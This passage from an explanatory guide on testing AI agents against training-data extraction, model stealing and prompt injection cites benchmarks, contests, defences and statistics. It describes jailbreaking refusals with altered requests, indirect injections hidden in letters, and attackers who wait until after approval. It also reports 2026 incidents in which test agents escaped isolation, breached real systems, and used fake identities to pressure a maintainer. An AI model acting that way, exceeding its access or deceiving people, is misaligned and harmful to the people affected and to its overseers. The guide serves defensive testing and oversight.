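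Outsiders have to find prompts that extract training data without seeing that data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they identified by checking the output against nine terabytes of public text. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The attack worked only on that model, but Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands more examples with two new attacks in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*.

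Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

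| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. They mostly chose books that an earlier study had found another model had heavily memorised. Even so, most of their attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a control, they tried the method on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the method failed, as it should have.

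Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025, and three of them acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. On 9 December, when the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Copying a model

To test for model extraction, evaluators build a copy from the model's answers. They measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs and how that agreement grows with the number of queries. If the copy is meant for practising forgeries, they should also check whether forgeries that fool the copy fool the original.

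A linear classifier is easier to copy if it returns exact scores. With 1,000 features, it has 1,000 weights and a threshold, and an attacker who sees exact scores can calculate all of them from 1,001 well-chosen queries. If the classifier returns only "forged" or "genuine", each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the attacker needs many times more queries. The forger who can make only twenty claims could not calculate the parameters in either case, but a thief who steals the stored parameters needs no queries.

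Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models. This layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the much larger vocabulary, so the scores cannot vary independently. In a toy model with two internal numbers and three tokens, the third score might always be the sum of the other two. Anyone who sees enough scores can find such patterns and use them to work out how many internal numbers there are and, up to a change of coordinates, the layer's parameters.

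OpenAI's interface showed only the most probable tokens, but users could bring others into view by raising their scores. For the small model ada, finding the number of internal values took fewer than 2 million queries and cost about $1, and recovering the layer took fewer than 20 million and cost about $4. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the first step took fewer than 40 million queries and cost $200. The researchers did not attempt the second step, which they estimated would cost $2,000.

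OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract earlier layers of the model, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. They left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the original's answers.

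### What the defences cost

Deduplication, the removal of repeated texts from the training data, takes comparatively few resources. The experiment with one to eight copies of a paper suggests that it should help, but searches for exact repeats miss reworded copies. It also did not help in one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, where memorised text made up 0.578% of the output of a deduplicated Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 0.453% for the ordinary version. This may be because the deduplicated models went through their smaller dataset about one and a half times, so they trained on many of the remaining texts twice.

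Private training is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee, but the noise it adds makes the model less accurate. Some theoretical work suggests that a model has to memorise unusual examples to reach its best accuracy. If so, the loss of accuracy would affect applicants with unusual documents most. The office would have to train its classifier at several values of ε and count the extra errors at each.

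Rate limits work best against attacks that need millions of queries. They would have done little to stop the extraction of a novel in 52 requests. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, and a provider who pools everyone's queries to catch this creates a new privacy risk. Providers can add noise to the scores or stop users from adjusting them, but honest customers use the scores and adjustments to control what a model writes.

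Removing secrets from the data before training prevents a model from repeating them, but someone has to find them first, and removing them may also remove what the model needs to learn. The office could black out names and numbers in its training documents, but forgers change those parts of a passport, so the model may need them to learn to detect forgeries. The office can more easily keep case files out of the language model's training data, because that model can look them up when it needs them. An attacker may then try to get at the files through the agent's tools.

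## Testing language models and agents against malicious instructions

The benefits office ranked the letter with hidden instructions as its most serious threat and planned to test a copy of the agent against it. An agent that passes may still fail on a letter the testers haven't tried, so most of the difficulty is in finding strong enough attacks.

### Why the database repair does not carry over

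When a clerk asks the agent to answer a letter, the software joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the letter into one sequence of tokens, called the prompt. The developer can put markers around the letter, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make the model more likely to ignore instructions between the markers, but a cleverly worded letter can weaken this effect.

With a parameterised query, the database determines what the command will do before it processes the user's input. A language model has no such earlier step, because it has to process a text to respond to it.

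In his December 2025 post, David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into misusing them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but he argues that owners of a language model can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

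His argument concerns how current models work and does not show how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model, the task and the attacker.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment that much of the later work uses. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an agent tools to read and change the data in each. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's instructions are placed where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a web page or an email that the agent reads while doing the user task.

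The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data to see, for example, whether any money moved. Some other benchmarks use a second language model to judge the outcome, but an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack that model.

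AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user task and does nothing for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. Suppose 100 pairs turn out like this:

| | Attacker fails | Attacker succeeds |
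|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the user task | 60 | 15 |
| Agent fails the user task | 15 | 10 |

Utility under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%. In the other 15 pairs, the attack failed but the user's task was not completed either. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the office would count those as successes.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is not capable enough to complete the attacker's task. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones tried to follow the injected instructions but failed. One injection task never worked against GPT-4o. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*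 (2026) describes a useful control, which is to test whether the agent can complete the injection task when given it as an ordinary request.

Small changes to an attack can greatly affect its success rate. A message that addressed GPT-4o as "the model" succeeded in 45.8% of pairs, compared with 23.7% for one that addressed it as Claude. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore designed AgentDojo as a framework to which testers can add their own attacks. Testers who run only the supplied attacks are using messages that model developers have been able to study since 2024.

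### The hijacking experiment

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. CAISI's *Technical Blog* of January 2025 reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI staff and AISI testers then designed attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of Workspace user tasks and measured them on other Workspace tasks, so that the result would not depend on the tasks used in development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An organisation that had run only the standard test would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they were designed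 only for Workspace.

The team spent several days fixing faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding more serious injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The average success rate over one set of five injection tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could give the attacker control of the user's computer. The average does not show this, so the benefits office should report each kind of harm separately.

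### What repetition does to a small risk

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
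|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If the office wants to limit an attacker who sends a hundred letters to about a 5% chance of success, the agent must resist all but one letter in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need around 6,000 independent attempts, all of which fail, and the result would apply only to the kinds of letter they tried.

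Real attempts are not independent. CAISI repeated each of its attacks on the five injection tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in practically every case. Some cases must have been far harder than average, and repeating the same attack did little to them. In an extreme case, a 2% success rate could mean that one letter in fifty always works and the rest never do, so resending a failed letter would achieve nothing. But an attacker who changes the letter after each failure may do better than a formula that assumes independence predicts.

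Testers can only measure how much repetition helps an attacker by repeating their attacks. Some studies use settings that hide the effect. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a second try helps an attacker less than it would against an agent with ordinary settings.

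Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to detect an attack. David C advises logging the agent's tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed calls may reveal the early attempts. The office would have to notice these attempts before one of the attacker's letters succeeds.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a contest that opened testing to the public, because a few testers can think of only so many attacks. AISI and several AI companies sponsored it. For a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

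Those totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7%. The researchers divided by user sessions, and there were evidently far fewer sessions than attempts. Indirect injections, which were hidden in data the agent read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The letter to the benefits office is an indirect injection.

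Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 good attacks from the contest and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. A single attack caused violations in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These attacks had all already worked on some model, so an attacker who started from nothing, rather than copying attacks from the internet, would probably need more tries.

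In a second contest with a harder goal, the organiser, Gray Swan, asked 464 participants to make agents do something harmful and then conceal it from the user in their final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, the agent marks an email about an urgent deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Concealment matters to the benefits office because its last defence is a clerk who reads a draft before sending it.

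Participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 passed, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues used the rate per attempt, which ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still defeated Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

Attacks that beat strong models transferred to weak ones much better than the reverse. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the collected attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testers who develop attacks on a cheap, weak model and then try them on a strong one will therefore overestimate the strong one's safety.

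Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. As with image classifiers, the rates are an upper bound only if somebody found the best attack, and a few skilled participants produced a large part of the successes.

CAISI contributed to the analysis of a large red-teaming competition for AI agents. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also mentions a separate evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US models. In the tests, hijacked models sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

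### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of those agents had only the protection that developers had trained into the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original tests. Its researchers, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that those rates came from testing with fixed lists of old attacks or with automated attacks that had too little computing power.

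The testers had four attacks and chose the most promising for each defence. The first used gradients, as in tests of image classifiers, but worked unreliably because text can only be changed in whole words. The second was a search in which a language model proposed variations of an injection, the testers scored each one against the defended system, and the best became the starting point for the next round. The third trained the attacking model on such scores. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants.

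Some of the defences deal with prompt injection and some with jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the developer's own rules.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds wording that an optimiser has tuned against harmful requests | 98% |
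| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks), StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to block suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |
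| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

The researchers kept each defence's original test where they could, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They do show that the earlier scores were a poor guide to security. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the search attack raised it to 96%. MELON depends on a second request that the attacker does not know. The search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and 95% of the time once the researchers told the model how MELON works.

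On a selection of cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. This comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, but it suggests that automated tests in late 2025 still missed attacks that people could find.

The attackers had more help than a letter writer would normally get. When they attacked the detectors, for example, their search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. A letter writer could get the same scores by running a copy of the detector, if the office used one that anyone can download. The researchers still think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

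### False alarms

Reports of a defence should state how much ordinary work the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In Debenedetti and colleagues' original tests, adding a detector cut the attack success rate to about 8%, and limiting the agent's tools cut it to 7.5%. But the agent completed far fewer tasks with the detector, which raised many false alarms that each stopped the agent.

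False alarms add up in the same way as attacks. Suppose a detector checks every result an agent's tools return and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. AgentDojo's longest user tasks need 18 tool calls. If the errors are independent, false alarms will stop the agent from finishing 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%, of such tasks even when there is no attack.

The office might send flagged letters to a clerk instead of stopping the agent. Suppose 20 of its 50,000 letters a year contain an injection. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters would produce 18 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take the clerk about 42 hours a year, which is manageable. If the detector flagged 10% of harmless letters, they would take more than 400 hours, and the clerk would probably stop reading flagged letters carefully.

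Malicious instructions are hard to detect in letters because honest applicants also write instructions. "Please send your reply to my new address" could come from someone who has moved or from a thief. The benchmark AgentDyn therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn to test a guard model that checks each action before the agent takes it, and reports both completed tasks and successful attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that many of the injections that evaded its detectors looked like ordinary office messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine letters.

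David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Filters and training are meant to stop the model from following malicious instructions. Other defences restrict what can happen when it still follows them. One of these is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. CAISI's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions that organisations already apply it to agents.

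AgentDojo's tool filter is a simple defense in which the agent chooses the tools that the user's request requires, and loses access to the rest, before it reads any outside text. If a clerk asks for a summary of a letter, the agent keeps only the tool for reading letters, so a hidden instruction can't make it send an email. The filter doesn't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of AgentDojo's pairs of user tasks and attacks. It also fails when the agent has to read something to find out which tools it needs.

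The office's top threat is of that type, because the agent must look up a case file and draft an email to answer an applicant, and an attacker who wants somebody else's file needs the same two tools. A better restriction is the rule, which David C takes from a discussion among developers, that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An applicant may see her own file, so the agent should be able to open only that file while it is reading her letter. Ordinary code would enforce this limit, so even a successful injection would get her only her own data.

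The office must verify who wrote the letter in a way that the letter cannot influence. If the agent takes the case number from the letter, a thief will give someone else's number. Old statements from other people in the same file also cause a problem, because the agent then processes text from people with different rights.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates decisions about actions from untrusted text. One language model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program, for example to find the sender's case, extract the question from the letter, look up the answer and draft a reply to the address on file. A second model reads the letter, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as the question. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each action, it applies fixed rules, such as never sending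 data from a case file to an address that appeared in a letter.

Attackers can raise their success rate against a filter by writing cleverer attacks, but if the software here is correct and the rules are right, no wording in the letter can add a step to the program. The letter can still corrupt the values. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing that tells the model to recommend that hotel, which requires no forbidden action. In the office, a letter could make the second model report a question that the applicant never asked.

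Planning before reading makes the agent less useful for tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. In one letter, an applicant might report a move, enclose a doctor's note and ask for two forms. The office could let the agent plan again after reading, which would bring the risk back, or pass such letters to a clerk. To measure the loss in usefulness, it could run both versions of the agent on a few hundred old letters and count how many each one finishes. It should also count the approvals each version requires, because clerks who have to approve every second action soon approve without looking.

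None of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* works this way, so their failure doesn't show whether CaMeL would withstand similar testing. Testers would look for mistakes in the rules, values that the software labels with the wrong origin, and harmful actions that the rules permit.

### Developers' figures for 2026 models

An office choosing a model in 2026 will find prompt-injection tests in the developers' own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes three tests from Gray Swan: an attack tool called Shade, a public arena and a bug bounty. The bounty pays people for attacks on agents in the software that customers use. A model could do well in one test and badly in another, because the attackers and the surrounding software differ.

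Gray Swan held the arena in late 2025 and at least five more times by August 2026, and its organisers had said they would design new scenarios for each round. A developer that reports a lower rate in August than a rival did in April may have a safer model or may have faced easier scenarios. AgentDojo has also changed, growing from 629 pairs to more than 900.

The choice of attacks can affect a test result more than any other factor. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 8.5% across all attempts in the contest and 45% on a selection of attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Both figures are correct, but if one developer published the first kind and another published the second, a buyer comparing them could easily pick the wrong model.

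Settings also affect results. For most models, the organisers turned off extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When they ran the selected attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 35% without reasoning and 30% with it. Developers may test their models with whichever setting they sell.

Running the same fixed set of attacks on every model would remove some of these differences, but developers could then train their models against that set. Gray Swan already gives companies the attacks that succeeded against their models so that they can improve the models. A later model may resist those attacks and still fall to new ones, as in CAISI's tests, where the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% with new attacks. The most useful comparison for a buyer is a fresh test of all the candidates, run by the same people with the same effort in the buyer's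 own software.

### Are these problems too vague to test?

In the opinion paper *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the evasion of image classifiers was. They warn that another decade of research may bring little real progress.

Researchers who attacked image classifiers could agree on a small problem, such as causing a wrong label by changing each pixel by no more than 8/255. Nobody has found a comparable limit for text, and any text may be an attack. People still find many of the worst prompts by hand, whereas gradient methods found the worst images automatically, so developers of defences cannot rely on a program to find the weaknesses in their work. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a result from March may be impossible to reproduce in June.

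Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but doubt that the worst case has improved much. The later contest supports both points. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, which is real protection against a casual attacker, but participants with thousands of tries still beat it in about a third of the scenarios. Rando and colleagues also address the objection that the old pixel problem was artificial and that researchers have now turned to the real one. They agree that showing a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define it exactly, but ask researchers who want to understand attacks to choose narrow problems that they can measure.

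Prompt injection is better suited to this than most of the problems in their paper. They note that the attacker's goal is often clear, and AgentDojo's code can check whether an email was sent without anyone having to judge whether the result was "harmful". Designs such as CaMeL narrow the problem further. Whether text in a letter can change the recipient of a case file is a precise question about ordinary software, and evaluators can answer it without listing every possible letter. The question of whether the drafted reply is accurate is still as vague as before, and the office still relies on its clerk to judge that.

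## Running the tests safely and reporting what they show

The benefits office plans to attack a copy of its agent. If the copy can still send real emails, a successful attack could deliver a real applicant's file to a stranger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their own tests had acted against real people or organisations.

### Agents that reached real systems

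In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face during internal tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

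The test environment had a barrier but lacked effective additional barriers and live monitoring. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI promises both and states that its product guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. An outside expert told The Stack that the environment seemed to have no monitoring beyond a recording of the models' output. OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about this. CyberScoop reports that staff will now receive alerts within 30 minutes.

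METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also reviewed the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore does not establish how the company handled the warning signs that Axios says appeared weeks before the breach.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open, although the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the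 two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs during the tests.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after writing in its reasoning that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents, but they do show that testers cannot rely on a model to stop itself.

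AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who approved changes. That person refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

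AISI had no detailed limits on what the agents could reach and no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped everything within an hour. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI thinks the errors encouraged the behaviour, though it also happened in runs with correct instructions.

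All of these tests measured hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The missing protections still matter in any test of an agent with tools, because testers deliberately try to make the agent do harmful things. Besides using invented case files, the benefits office should replace the email tool with one that writes messages to a file, and give the agent a login that works only on the test system.

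Containment can make a test less realistic. Agents in a hacking test may need tools from the internet, and Anthropic wants a wider discussion of when internet access is worth the risk. The office's test loses little realism when its agent is disconnected, because the attacks arrive in letters that the testers can put into the system themselves.

### The NCSC's checklist

The NCSC (2026) responded on 5 August with a statement from Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, and warned that detecting incidents after they happened would not be enough. On 20 August, the agency published interim advice for organisations that run autonomous agents. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

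Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, gives a detailed account of the advice. For a team about to test an agent, the main points make a short checklist:

- Block network connections by default and allow only those that the task needs. For the riskiest work, disconnect the environment completely and download any tools beforehand.
- Give the agent only the permissions it needs, with passwords and keys that expire as soon as practical. A separate program can add a key to each request so that the agent never sees it.
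- Give each agent its own identity, distinct from any employee's. If it contacts outside systems, make its traffic easy to trace back to the organisation.
- Have somebody watch the agent's actions and network traffic live, and protect the logs against alteration.
- Make sure that somebody can stop the agent immediately. This may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the language model as well as closing the program.

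The office should rehearse stopping a test before the first attack and time how long it takes. It could also run early experiments during office hours, as the NCSC suggests, because more people are available to intervene then. AISI's incident began on Saturday 25 July.

A closed network would have kept the agents in Anthropic's and AISI's tests away from outside systems, but at OpenAI the models broke through the isolation. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer works.

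The agency also wants clear written limits on what an agent may do, but advises against relying on prompts alone. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where the models could look, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. Better instructions might have helped in both cases, but removing a connection is more reliable because a model can ignore instructions.

Some of this advice predates the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes earlier guidance for organisations to monitor agents for unexpected activity and plan for loss of control.

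### What zero successes can show

Suppose the office's testers draw 300 letters at random from a large collection of known attacks, and none of them works. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 4.9% for a rate of 1%, and smaller for higher rates. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

For n failures and no successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

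p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30.

| Trials, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The limits in the table are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error lies above the limit. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, which would raise the limit for 20 trials from 13.9% to 16.8%. A report should state which kind of interval it uses.

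The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but repeats of the same letter are not. If the testers sent 30 letters ten times each, and each letter either always worked or never did, the 300 results would amount to only 30 independent trials and the upper limit would be 9.5%.

AISI's runs were not all independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, so the observed rate was about seven times as high for Mythos 5. A standard confidence interval for either rate would be too narrow, because it assumes that the runs did not influence each other.

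The limit also applies only to letters drawn from the same collection in the same way. A clean result on them is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new letter written for it, as CAISI's hijacking experiment showed. Even a thief who uses the collection doesn't have to pick at random and can try repeatedly.

### Attackers who wait for approval

An attacker can also stay inactive until a system has passed its tests. In the October preprint *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) works out how much damage such an attacker can do. Singh assumes the attacker can alter what an agent reads, so the model itself does not have to be deceptive.

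Suppose the office monitors its agent during a trial period, approves it, and then stops checking. A thief can behave like an ordinary applicant during the trial and start his attacks after the approval. The trial data would then be the same as if he did not exist, so no statistical test of that data could detect him, however many letters it includes.

Singh shows that the expected number of extra violations, compared with no attack, can be at least:

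H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

H is the number of unchecked tasks after approval, v is the violation rate when the attacker is active, p is the violation rate without an attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that an unattacked system gets approval. If the office handles 1,000 letters without checks, v is 50%, p is zero and 1 − γ is 95%, the formula gives 475 violations.

The number of test trials does not appear in the formula. Longer testing can delay the attack, but it reduces the later damage only if it also makes the office less likely to approve an agent that nobody is attacking. The original confidence limit can still be correct for the test period, but the office has no grounds for applying it afterwards.

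Singh tried this strategy on simulated robots controlled by language models. The attack hid collision warnings from the models that planned the robots' movements. An episode counted as a violation if the planned movements brought the robots too close together. The system passed after three clean episodes. After approval, violations occurred in 34 of the 36 valid episodes, compared with 9 of 40 in ordinary operation.

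Three episodes is a very short test. Singh's approval rule only had to exclude a violation rate of 88% or more, a setting chosen to study the problem, not as a safety standard. Stricter tests soon require many more episodes. In another robot scenario, where the reference rate was 45%, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 episodes on average, and an attacker could wait for those to finish.

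The more controlled experiment used AgentDojo's simulated bank. Singh took 48 test histories that had all led to approval and continued each one for four more tasks, once with an injection attack and once without. The attacked versions produced 96 violations in 192 tasks. The unattacked versions produced none in 191 tasks, and the remaining task timed out. Even if the timeout counts as a violation, the attack caused an average of 1.98 extra violations per four-task run, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

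A real attacker may not know exactly when approval happens. Singh therefore gave a language model the attacker's role and a signal that read "review" 80% of the time during testing and 20% afterwards. On average, the model put the chance that testing had ended at 7% during the test and 74% after it. When the signal was pure chance, the estimates were 14% and 49%.

The informative signal also raised the number of violations after approval from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks. This result is less certain because some runs did not produce a valid outcome. When Singh counted those runs in the way least favourable to the finding, the difference shrank to 0.28 and its 95% interval included zero.

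The strategy works only if the attacker keeps his access, can tell when approval happens, and faces no checks that could reverse it. The first two conditions are easy to meet at the benefits office, since anybody can send a letter and the office will probably announce its new service. The office can prevent the third by continuing to check drafts after approval and being willing to withdraw it.

Singh tested a monitor that does this. It compares how well the results so far fit the expected violation rate with how well they fit a range of higher rates. If the higher rates fit better by a large enough factor, the monitor stops the agent permanently. With a factor of 20, an unattacked system whose violation rate stays at or below the expected one has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

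In 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current reading. It raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. Part of the improvement came from the agent completing fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 before the monitor stopped it, but violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to about 0.31.

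The monitor needs accurate records of violations, so it would not help if the clerks failed to notice bad drafts. It also cannot undo what happened before the alarm. All the experiments were simulations in which Singh installed the attacks, and the code and detailed records are not public. The experiments show that the strategy can work, but not how often real attackers use it.

### What the report should contain

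A manager who reads the test report has to decide whether to use the agent, and an engineer may have to repeat the test a year later. Both need the following information:

- The threat model.
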